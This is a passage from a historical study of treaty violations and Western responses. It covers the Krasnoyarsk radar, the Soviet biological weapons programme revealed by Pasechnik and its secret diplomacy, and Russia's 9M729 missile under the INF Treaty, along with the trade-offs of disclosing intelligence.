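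Even in this heavily publicised case, the formal charge was milder than most of the agencies involved thought justified. On missile defence, however, the administration tended towards the harsher interpretation. It said in public reports that the radar and other Soviet activities suggested preparations for a national defence, but Webster told Reagan that the site was probably chosen to fill a gap in warning coverage, and that intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the radar could direct a defence at all.

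Doubts about American motives did the most harm to the larger claim about a national defence. Critics quoted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* said the complaints were part of a plan to rewrite the treaty so that SDI could go ahead. NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the larger claim. The charge that the radar was illegal survived because even people who distrusted Reagan could check its location on a map.

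The same doubts limited what the United States could do about the violation. Webster predicted that the Soviets would describe a declaration of material breach as a way of escaping the treaty and winning support for SDI. Max Kampelman, a senior arms negotiator, thought everyone would see the declaration as preparation for withdrawal. At least one person at the meeting, the president's science adviser William Graham, would have welcomed withdrawal. He said the treaty constrained the United States far more than the Soviet Union. Podvig and Woolf think the American demand for complete dismantling may have been too harsh but probably helped to protect the treaty, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

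## The Soviet germ weapons programme, 1989–1992

In October 1989, the month Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He described a secret programme to develop germ weapons, a far more serious violation than the radar. The British and American governments believed him, but for more than two years they kept his evidence secret and pressed the Soviet leadership in private. They gained visits to some of the laboratories, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not admit to the programme, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

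### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but they may work on dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. A British draft had also banned weapons research and provided for on-site inspections. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The convention still has no verification system, a gap that UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) treats as one of the hardest problems in the field.

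On the day he signed the convention, Richard Nixon privately told Henry Kissinger that it was a "silly biological warfare thing which doesn't mean anything" (quoted in Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2011).

A germ weapons laboratory is much harder to recognise than a radar. From a satellite it looks like any other laboratory, and even an inspector inside may see only equipment that a vaccine maker would use. A member of the convention that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any inquiry there. That left the matter largely to Britain and the United States, which now had evidence against the Soviet Union. All three were the convention's depositaries, the states that keep its official documents.

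### What Pasechnik revealed

Pasechnik had directed an institute in Leningrad that belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet government had created in 1973 to hide weapons work. He first described it publicly in an interview with Urban for *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). His institute studied how to make germs more effective as weapons, using weakened vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. A plant at Obolensk, outside Moscow, produced the real plague and anthrax bacteria. Another laboratory, at Koltsovo in Siberia, worked on lethal viruses, and scientists tested the results on tethered animals on an island in the Aral Sea.

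From 1985 Biopreparat's leaders ordered intensive work on plague, which they hoped to make resistant to the antibiotics Western doctors would use. Pasechnik doubted that plague would be much use on a battlefield, because a battle could be over before anyone fell ill. But he thought plague bombs could kill about half the people in a city of 100,000. He said he had defected out of disgust with the work, and that he learned only afterwards that it broke a treaty.

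He had seen only part of the programme. Leitenberg counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities across three ministries and Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making germ agents if war with the United States seemed likely. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

Western governments had suspected such a programme since 1979, when anthrax broke out near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. By the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had gathered a good deal of evidence. A U.S. State Department cable (1989), sent months before Pasechnik defected, contains private questions to Moscow about the Sverdlovsk laboratory. But David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later took part in the visits to Soviet laboratories, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that it took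 Pasechnik to get the attention of senior policymakers.

### The private complaints and the Soviet replies

President George Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection, and did not raise the germ weapons programme. Hoffman (2010) reports in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* that Britain had quietly shared Pasechnik's account with the United States. Bush's silence at Malta is weak evidence that he was playing the matter down, because Pasechnik's debriefing took several months and Bush's advisers may not have known in early December how much of his account to believe.

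Soviet officials were already preparing for awkward questions. Hoffman reconstructed their discussions from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who had privately admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed slightly more openness. The Soviet Union would tell the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation, and would exchange some information with the Americans.

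Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that there had been no accident at the military laboratory. He added that an exchange with the Americans would contradict the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The officials who wanted to tell foreigners slightly more had lost the dispute within a week.

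On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint démarche saying they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large secret programme. The two governments also made clear that they hoped to settle the matter without public discussion.

Sources differ on the date of the démarche. Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, and the press article *Planning a Plague* puts it in April. The Soviet records suggest May. They include detailed notes of the meeting by Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's deputy, and a letter dated 15 May that Gorbachev asked for in response.

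Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo (the party's ruling committee), wrote that letter. It gave Gorbachev a selective account of the programme, and Hoffman takes it to show that Soviet officials lied to each other and to their president as well as to foreigners. Hoffman thinks it unclear how much Gorbachev knew before the letter, but Leitenberg says the Politburo's records prove that Gorbachev knew of an illegal programme while he was denying it to Western leaders.

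On the day he wrote to Gorbachev, Zaikov also signed a note proposing instructions for Shevardnadze's coming talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. The CPSU Politburo (1990) approved the instructions, which run to many pages, on 16 May. Under the short passage on biological weapons, Shevardnadze was to welcome recent consultations and propose an agreement on "increased transparency". The passage does not mention the démarche or hint that the accusation might be true.

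Baker raised the programme on about 17 May, during a sightseeing trip with Shevardnadze to a monastery town outside Moscow. They had two interpreters in the car but no aides. Baker gave him a short paper setting out what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that he "didn't think it could be so" but would look into it.

Bush and Gorbachev discussed the matter alone at Camp David on 2 June. If the Soviet records are accurate, Bush was hesitant and said he was not sure about the charge. Six days later, Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev more bluntly that Britain had information about Soviet work on biological weapons and was gravely concerned. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet Union apparently had facilities in the field, "but not quite in this direction".

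Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply, which Shevardnadze delivered on 1 August. It included the statement "We have no biological weapons." Earlier, Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, had brought Karpov a draft answer to the démarche, and Karpov had told him that he knew none of it was true. Shevardnadze seems to have known too. He alluded to the episode in his memoirs as an "unpleasant story" and added that lying was always unproductive.

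In his August reply, Shevardnadze also offered to let the Americans visit any biological facility named in their paper, and to invite American scientists to work there. He acknowledged that the Soviet Union's credibility and prestige were at stake. Eleven weeks of private pressure had produced a false denial and an offer of access that could expose that denial if the Soviets honoured it.

### The visits of January 1991

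Diplomats then spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team, the rules for recording, and vaccinations. Gorbachev had at first invited the inspectors without asking for anything in return, but by late 1990 his officials also wanted visits to American sites. Kelly believes the delay gave the Soviets time to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs, claiming that quarantine rules forbade entry. At Koltsovo technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground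 salt.

Kelly thought the team's findings strongly confirmed Pasechnik's account, though no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Alibekov, who had helped host the visits, confirmed after moving to the United States in 1992 that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors.

Baker told Gorbachev in March 1991 that the Soviet programme was "colossal". Gorbachev asked whether this might be fantasy, and Baker said he did not think so. Leitenberg estimates that by July, British and American leaders, ministers and ambassadors had pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times without getting them to close the programme.

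That December a Soviet team visited four American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas. They found derelict weapons-filling lines and storage bunkers from the programme that Nixon had ended in 1969. The Soviets claimed these showed that the United States had kept a capability it could revive. Some Soviet officials may have believed something like this, since Gorbachev's advisers had told him the United States still had a programme. Before the convention opened for signature, American intelligence had fed the Soviets false reports of an American programme through a double agent. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that those reports did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat.

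### Yeltsin's admission and the end of inspections

Boris Yeltsin became the leader of an independent Russia when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Under American pressure, he soon acknowledged that his country had run an offensive programme, and in April 1992 he banned further work on it. The Russian newspaper *Izvestiya* ran a report, listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, under a headline stating that the work had been under way and "we were deceived". Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials in charge, but he left them in their posts.

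In August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the senior American diplomat, wrote privately to Andrei Kozyrev, Russia's foreign minister. New information from a defector suggested that parts of the programme were continuing. According to the letter, which Urban obtained, this was happening "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Hurd and Eagleburger alleged that Russian scientists were working on a strain of plague resistant to 16 antibiotics, for offensive use, and warned that the issue could undermine confidence in Russia's relations with both countries.

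About three weeks later the three governments issued a joint statement in Moscow, now usually called the Trilateral Statement or Agreement. It recorded Russia's assurances that it had ended its offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test facilities, and that Yeltsin had ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. Hurd and Eagleburger had just told Kozyrev something quite different. The statement did not endorse the assurances, and the inquiry hinted at a problem, but anyone who read only the statement would have thought the British and Americans much more satisfied than they were. This is the clearest muted response in the case, judged by the difference between what the governments believed privately and what they said publicly.

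The inquiry met that November and found nothing wrong. The British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators mostly watched. Inspectors visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, including Obolensk for a second time. At the other three they saw signs of past illegal activity, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and room for weapons-filling equipment. The Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the inspectors could not enter a suspicious building next door without giving up a visit elsewhere.

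The Russians had the right to return visits, which caused trouble for Washington. The drug company Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russian team. The industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the convention.

Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories, the centre of the programme, failed. Russian negotiators insisted on settling detailed rules and definitions first, and wanted access to American military laboratories overseas. The process ended in April 1996, when Russia's foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and got no answer. Kelly blames Russia for refusing to give a full account. He also says Western governments lacked the collective will to continue, because they had other business with Russia that they thought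 they were more likely to settle.

### Why London and Washington kept quiet

In the spring of 1990 the United States needed Gorbachev's agreement on several larger matters. In its instructions of 16 May, the Politburo called a united Germany inside NATO "politically and psychologically unacceptable", and Soviet troops were still stationed in East Germany. The two governments were also negotiating a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons, limits on conventional forces in Europe, an agreement on chemical weapons and rules for monitoring nuclear tests. American officials had already warned that the Senate might not approve START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, and news of a secret plague programme would have given senators a much stronger reason to reject the treaty.

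Gorbachev was also losing his hold on power. The National Security Archive's *Washington Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020) lists the Soviet economic crisis and the stand-off with the Baltic republics among the main subjects of the June summit. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2010) show that the Americans realised there how much pressure he was under at home. A public accusation would have forced him either to defend a lie or to admit that he did not control his armed forces. Kelly writes that the political turmoil tended to moderate the pressure the two governments could apply.

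The timing helps to separate these motives. Germany was united in October 1990 and Bush signed START in July 1991, but the Americans and British were still complaining in private in August 1992. German unification could no longer have been a reason for discretion by then, though START may have been, because the Senate did not approve it until that October. Western governments also remained concerned about the leader's position, first Gorbachev's and then Yeltsin's. Even as Hurd and Eagleburger accused Russia of cheating, they took care to assume that Yeltsin knew nothing about it. Urban thought germ weapons gave Western governments a better reason to want a strong Yeltsin than almost anything else did.

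Protecting a partner's leader makes sense if he wants to end the violation and is likely to succeed once he is stronger. Neither condition clearly held. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. According to Hoffman, he may have done so because he shared the military's aims, had received false assurances or feared a confrontation. Yeltsin condemned the programme and then lost interest. The argument for protecting a leader is also hard to disprove, because his weakness can explain every failure to comply and justify waiting longer.

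The need to protect Pasechnik is a weaker explanation for the secrecy. No British newspaper published his name until January 1993, and he and his family may well have needed protection. But the Soviets knew he had gone and could guess what he would say, so secrecy did not stop them from identifying the source. Any sources still working inside the programme were a better reason for discretion, and Urban suspected that Western intelligence had recruited some after Pasechnik defected. However, governments could have made the general charge that the programme existed without publishing details that would expose those sources.

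Before Pasechnik defected, the public and Congress could already learn that Washington suspected a Soviet germ weapons programme. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* had described Soviet work on disease agents as a breach of the convention. The governments withheld the evidence that turned this disputed suspicion into a confident judgement. It is uncertain how much of that evidence congressional committees heard in 1990, since the papers Hoffman published come from Soviet files and do not show this. In the following years, compliance reports to Congress said there was a problem, but until 1995 they presented Yeltsin as a leader who wanted to solve it.

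Britain told the United States about the programme, and the two governments handled the matter between themselves. They did not make a formal complaint to the Security Council, which would have informed the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Those members met in September 1991 to review the treaty. The Soviet government had hoped to remove American concerns before that meeting, which gave Washington some leverage.

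### Whether publicity would have worked better

*Germs*, a book by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, says the British were eager to expose the Soviet lies, perhaps by putting Pasechnik in a television documentary. *White House aided Moscow* (2014), a polemical blog post, quotes the passage and claims that the White House interfered to spare Gorbachev embarrassment. The post is a poor source for American motives. But if the account in *Germs* is right, people who knew the evidence well thought it was reasonable to go public.

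Quiet pressure achieved some results, even though 15 approaches failed. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places inspected and made the rest of his account more credible. Kelly also credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission and with the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk. He had a personal stake in the visits, but he is also willing to be critical, saying that the Trilateral Agreement "failed dramatically". Some of the laboratories changed their work because they ran out of money, and would have done so without outside pressure.

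Earlier public accusations had achieved less. American governments had complained about Soviet germ weapons since 1980 and received only denials. But they had no witness from inside the programme, and the yellow rain affair had made their complaints easy to dismiss. A public accusation in 1990, backed by such a witness, would have been far more convincing.

Public pressure might well have failed to end the germ weapons programme, even though the same Soviet leaders gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar under such pressure. The radar was unfinished, visible to everyone and of little military value, whereas the germ weapons programme was working, and Yazov and his generals wanted to keep it. Gorbachev could also abandon the radar without discovering that his officials had misled him.

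The Soviet papers offer evidence for both sides. Yazov resisted even a limited exchange because it would contradict earlier denials, so another round of public accusation and denial might have made an admission even harder. But Shevardnadze offered visits in a statement that began with his country's credibility, which suggests that the private complaints put pressure on the Soviets partly because they feared exposure. An open-ended promise of discretion reduced that fear.

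Events after 1992 show that publicity alone would not have been enough. By early 1993 Yeltsin had admitted the old programme existed and Pasechnik had told his story on British television, yet the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

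The danger to Gorbachev was also real. In August 1991 Yazov and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, joined the attempted coup against him. Nobody can say whether a public scandal over germ weapons would have discredited men like them or brought the coup forward.

Between silence and a public campaign, Britain and the United States had another option. They could have told Gorbachev privately that they would publish their evidence by a certain date, such as the opening of the 1991 review conference, unless inspectors had seen the military laboratories. According to records of the approaches, officials made specific demands and sent inspectors to check the answers, so the quiet diplomacy was genuine. But the records contain very little about what would happen if the Soviets kept lying. When Urban asked the British minister Douglas Hogg about this in 1993, Hogg conceded that beyond political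 pressure the West's options were "limited".

One penalty came much later, in April 2002, when the American government refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). The decision held up American aid for securing and dismantling Russian weapons, so it also hurt one of the few programmes that gave outsiders access to former weapons laboratories.

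## Russia's banned cruise missile, 2008–2019, and the protection of intelligence sources

In 2008 Russia began flight-testing a cruise missile that, according to the United States and its NATO allies, broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. American officials suspected a violation by the end of 2011, complained to Moscow in May 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014. They did not name the missile until late 2017, and when the treaty ended in 2019 they had still not published their most important evidence. That evidence lay in details of missile tests that Russia had tried to disguise, so officials had a stronger reason for secrecy than in the Krasnoyarsk case, where Washington could make its charge without revealing much about how it knew.

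### How the missile broke the treaty

The treaty barred both countries from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. The two governments destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, finishing in 1991. Their right to inspect each other's sites expired in 2001, and after that each had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

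The treaty also contained an exemption for testing. A country developing a missile for ships or aircraft could fire it from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had used this exemption in a 2018 statement from his office, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first fired the missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

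Each set of tests looked lawful on its own, because the treaty allowed the long flights if the missile was meant for ships and the short ones if it could not fly any further. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that it could launch from a truck at targets across most of Europe.

The American case therefore depended on showing that the same missile had flown in both sets of tests. The missile's range was also hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that a cruise missile can change direction and come down long before it runs out of fuel, so one flight is weak evidence of how far it could go. Analysts also need to know its weight and how much fuel it carries.

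### What Washington disclosed, and when

American intelligence knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile, but thought it might be for ships or aircraft. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in December 2015 that the government had "no information or indication in 2008" of a violation, and that the evidence emerged in 2011. Her testimony is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Year Later* (2016). From then on the government released the details in stages:

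| Date | Audience | What Washington disclosed | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2011 | Congress, in classified briefings | A concern about compliance | The whole matter, from allies and the public |
| May 2013 | Russia | Its concern about the tests | The missile's designation |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | Tests of a ground-launched cruise missile | A formal judgement that they broke the treaty |
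| July 2014 | The public | A finding that Russia had violated the treaty | Which missile it meant, and the evidence |
| 2017 | The public | That it had given Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved | The coordinates and names themselves |
| November 2017 | The public | The missile's designation, 9M729 | How the tests had broken the treaty |
| November 2018 | The public | The two sets of tests | Proof that the same missile flew in both |

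Christopher Ford, then a National Security Council official, named the missile in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. A year later, Coats gave what The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) called the most detailed US account to date.

Officials gave two main reasons for withholding so much. One was that the information was classified, so at public hearings they repeatedly deferred questions about the missile to closed sessions. Coats later said that Russia was requesting more detail to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Gottemoeller gave the other, procedural reason in December 2014, when a congresswoman asked why the finding had taken more than two years. She said that intelligence agencies and several departments had to examine the evidence, because it was "a very serious matter to call a country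 in violation of a treaty" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Russian Arms Control Cheating and the Administration's Responses*, 2015).

For part of this period the government was more certain in private than in public. In January 2014 a State Department spokeswoman said the matter was under review and she did not want to prejudge the outcome. The New York Times article *U.S. Says Russia Tested Missile, Despite Treaty* (2014) quoted other officials anonymously as saying there was no question that the tests ran counter to the treaty. The newspaper's *U.S. Says Russia Tested Cruise Missile, Violating Treaty* (2014) reported that President Barack Obama's most senior advisers agreed unanimously in early July that Russia had committed a serious violation. Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin about the finding in late July.

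The response was muted, but only fairly mildly and for a short time. The anonymous officials may not have spoken for every agency, and a government that has not finished its review is entitled to say so. But the administration was also using the time to look for a settlement that would save the treaty and preserve the chance of further cuts in nuclear weapons.

### New START and the fear of a missile race

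In February 2014 two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress about the missile in order to protect New START. In 2010 the Senate had debated that treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. News that Russia was cheating on an existing treaty could have led some senators to vote against New START.

Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START, told the House in 2014 that officials did not believe Russia was violating the INF Treaty while they were negotiating New START or while the Senate was considering it. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the order of the tests supports her, since Russia launched the missile from a fixed site before it used a mobile launcher. If American intelligence had seen only the fixed-site launches by 2010, it had seen nothing clearly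 illegal. Coats gave the same order of events in 2018, when he was serving a Republican president who had no reason to protect Obama's officials. But he did not say when the first mobile launch took place, and an analyst may have had suspicions in 2010 that never reached Gottemoeller.

Politics had more influence on what happened after 2011. In his 2013 State of the Union address, Obama promised to seek further nuclear reductions, which some officials hoped would be part of his legacy. They also knew that Congress was very unlikely to approve another treaty while the missile dispute was unresolved. The administration therefore had good reason to want Russia to stop, but also to avoid declaring a violation it might not be able to reverse.

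By January 2014, John Kerry had been secretary of state for almost a year and had not raised the tests with Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, although he had stressed the general importance of keeping arms agreements. Kerry had attended a classified briefing in November 2012 as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and he reportedly worried that the suspected violation could endanger future agreements. Gottemoeller had complained to Russian officials several times, and they told her that they had investigated and considered the case closed.

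Members of Congress who had heard the evidence pushed the administration to do more. Two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Obama in April 2013 that his officials had offered no assurance of "any concrete action". Republican senators delayed Gottemoeller's promotion and proposed a law requiring the White House to report what it had told NATO. A committee of senior officials only then decided that Gottemoeller should brief the allies. She did so in Brussels on 17 January 2014, about two years after Congress learned of the concern.

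The allies had their own reasons to favour restraint. The treaty had removed the Soviet missiles aimed at them and the American ones based on their territory, and they told Washington that they wanted it to survive. Sergei Ivanov, an earlier Russian defence minister, had proposed that both countries abandon the treaty, and President George W. Bush had been reluctant partly because NATO valued it. If the United States had responded to the violation by leaving, Russia could have deployed the missile openly and in any number. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in 2014 that the administration did not want an "escalatory cycle of action and reaction".

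This fear helps explain the cautious American response, but it explains much less of the secrecy. After January 2014 the allies knew about the tests, and the public accusation six months later did not start a missile race. The allies became alarmed in October 2018, when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reported that the decision had fuelled fears of an arms race, and that Coats was travelling to Brussels to explain it.

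### What the secrecy cost

The secrecy allowed Russia to reply that the United States had shown no evidence. American officials answered that they had given the Russians more than enough information to identify the missile. Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that Russia could identify it. The Russian government probably understood the charge despite the missing details, but withholding them made the charge easier to dismiss in public.

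For more than four years, Russia refused to acknowledge that there was any such missile. When the United States published the missile's name, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but said that it could not fly 500 kilometres. Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. Russia was still denying a violation, but outsiders could now examine its claim.

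Until then, independent experts had been guessing. News reports in 2013 focused on the RS-26, a ballistic missile that Russia had tested at medium range. It was probably legal, because Russia had also flown it more than 5,500 kilometres, which made it a long-range missile under the treaty. That August, *Don't blame Moscow* (2013), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued from public evidence that claims of a Russian violation "don't hold water". Gottemoeller had by then raised the cruise missile with Moscow.

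Attention then shifted to the R-500, a short-range cruise missile. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* called it a more serious concern than the RS-26 but found little hard information about it. The suspicion about the R-500 was wrong too. In August 2014, a diplomatic source told the Arms Control Association that Washington had ruled it out. Several of these experts supported arms control and might have been useful critics of Russia, since nobody could accuse them of looking for an excuse to leave the treaty.

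Podvig and Woolf argue that the piecemeal disclosure also made a settlement harder. The two governments never agreed on the basic facts, whereas in the Krasnoyarsk dispute both knew which building was at issue and where it stood. The treaty's commission, which could have examined technical details in private, did not meet to discuss the missile until November 2016. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to correct it, while Russia claimed not to know what correction would satisfy the Americans.

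Fuller disclosure might not have saved the treaty. Russia had disliked it for years, and relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine. Gottemoeller told Congress in 2015 that exposing the programme had done Russia significant harm and that Russia could no longer pursue it freely. Yet Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016. The Soviet Union gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after Gorbachev decided he wanted new agreements more than the radar, but Putin showed no sign of making a similar choice.

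By January 2019 the United States and Russia had no common basis for a technical solution. Russia offered to display the missile if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that they could not determine the missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy it. Russia then showed the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés, but NATO governments stayed away. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Trump withdrew partly because of Russia's violation and partly to match the medium-range missiles of China, which had never joined the treaty.

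### What a released secret gives away

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal another state's violation but hold back because proving it would expose their sources and methods. Their earlier model explained why a government might instead hide a violation to keep others from copying it.

Evidence can reveal a lot about its source. If a government publishes an intercepted conversation, the speakers learn that someone was listening to that line, and they can stop using it. A satellite photograph shows how much detail the camera can pick out, and its angle and shadows help experts work out when the satellite passed over, so the violator can move equipment at other times. A document may be the most dangerous thing to publish, because if only a few people had a copy, investigators know whom to question.

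For the 9M729, the United States had to explain how it knew that the missile on the mobile launcher was the one that had flown from the fixed site. The proof might have come from images, a person inside the programme, or telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back about its performance. Publishing it would have shown Russia which of these to block before its next test. The United States would then have found it harder to track the missile's production and deployment, which it most needed to do once it knew Russia was cheating.

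Officials have to weigh the possible loss of a source against the value of persuading people. Suppose they value persuading an audience at 10 points and think publishing the evidence would raise their chance of doing so from 30 to 70 per cent. Publishing then gains them 4 points on average. If it also gives the violator a 50 per cent chance of finding and closing a source worth 6 points, they lose 3 points on average. They should therefore publish, but by a margin of only 1 point.

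The answer changes if the audience that matters most has already seen the evidence in private. Suppose that audience is already 70 per cent likely to be persuaded, and publication would raise the likelihood only to 80 per cent. The gain falls to 1 point, the harm from publication is still 3, and the officials should keep the secret. The United States was roughly in this position after it showed its evidence to some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion. It had convinced the governments whose help it needed, so it had less to gain from convincing everyone else.

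This way of deciding is reasonable but easy to abuse. The officials who estimate the source's value may be the same people publication would embarrass, and nobody outside the government can check their estimate without learning the secret.

### Giving secrets to an international body

Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation can reduce the dilemma if it can receive, analyse and act on intelligence without letting it spread. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

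The arrangement works because inspectors can use secret intelligence as a lead without having to present it as proof. A government might tell the agency privately that a certain building contains undeclared nuclear equipment, and the agency can then ask to visit. If its inspectors find the equipment, it can publish what they saw and leave out the tip. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes the two kinds of organisation as complementary. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go in and confirm or disprove a suspicion.

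Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence that governments had disclosed to the IAEA and combined it with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the agency improved its ability to protect secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result follows closely from the theory, but the fall in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to better protection of secrets, because the agency also gained stronger inspection powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and the end of the Cold War changed several countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. The number of suspected facilities also depends partly on where intelligence agencies look.

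Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that sharing secrets in this way gives the informed states quiet influence. A government can pass on what it knows about an enemy and say nothing about a friend. Even if the agency's inspectors handle every tip honestly, they may investigate only the countries that the best-informed governments dislike. Other members cannot easily correct this because they do not know what those governments withheld.

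The agency may also receive wrong or forged material. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document, said to be Iranian, with calculations of the yield of a nuclear weapon. It had come from a country that the agency did not name in its report. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs wrote in Foreign Policy (2012) that too little was known about the document for it to add anything to the case against Iran, although there was already plenty of other evidence that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. He was more concerned that the agency's growing reliance on information from outside parties could damage its reputation, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*.

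Some IAEA members wanted firmer rules on intelligence. A statement quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* asked the governing board to regulate how the agency receives and handles it, and warned of "great potential for misuse", citing Iraq, Iran and Syria. Russia's representative had made similar points in October 2014. Governments that expect inspectors to investigate them or their friends have a reason to make intelligence harder to share. But Iraq is a fair example of the risk, because the intelligence that governments cited before the 2003 invasion was badly wrong.

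The INF Treaty's commission was a forum where the United States, Russia and other former Soviet states could discuss complaints, but it had no inspectors of its own who could act as independent witnesses. The NATO allies partly filled this gap, because they could say that they had seen the evidence and believed it. But because they were American allies, Russia had no more reason to accept their word than Washington's.

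### When secrecy is a reason and when it is a pretext

Protecting sources is a weaker argument for secrecy when the violator already knows the evidence. By 2017 the United States had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies that built the missile and the Russian designation of the vehicle that carried its launcher. Keeping these details from the public could not hide them from Russia. Secrecy may have kept other countries from learning what American intelligence could see, and it left Russia more room to back down quietly, but these are separate arguments for it.

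The argument is much stronger for the proof that linked the two sets of tests. In November 2018 the Trump administration had a strong incentive to publish that proof, because it was trying to convince sceptical allies that it was right to leave the treaty, but it did not. Officials who withhold evidence that would help them probably do think it is too sensitive to release.

Source protection does not explain why the public heard no accusation before July 2014. The finding the government published that month identified no missile and cited no evidence, so it exposed no sources. Officials could have made an equally vague charge as soon as they were sure. They waited for the formal review, talks with Moscow and a political decision. Any of these may have been a good reason for delay, but none had much to do with protecting spies or satellites.

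Whether a government shares a secret with people who can keep it also matters. The Obama administration briefed members of Congress from late 2011, which seems inconsistent with a plan to hide the matter. By contrast, Kissinger's office had kept the 1973 silo report from the American official who would have had to raise it with the Soviets.

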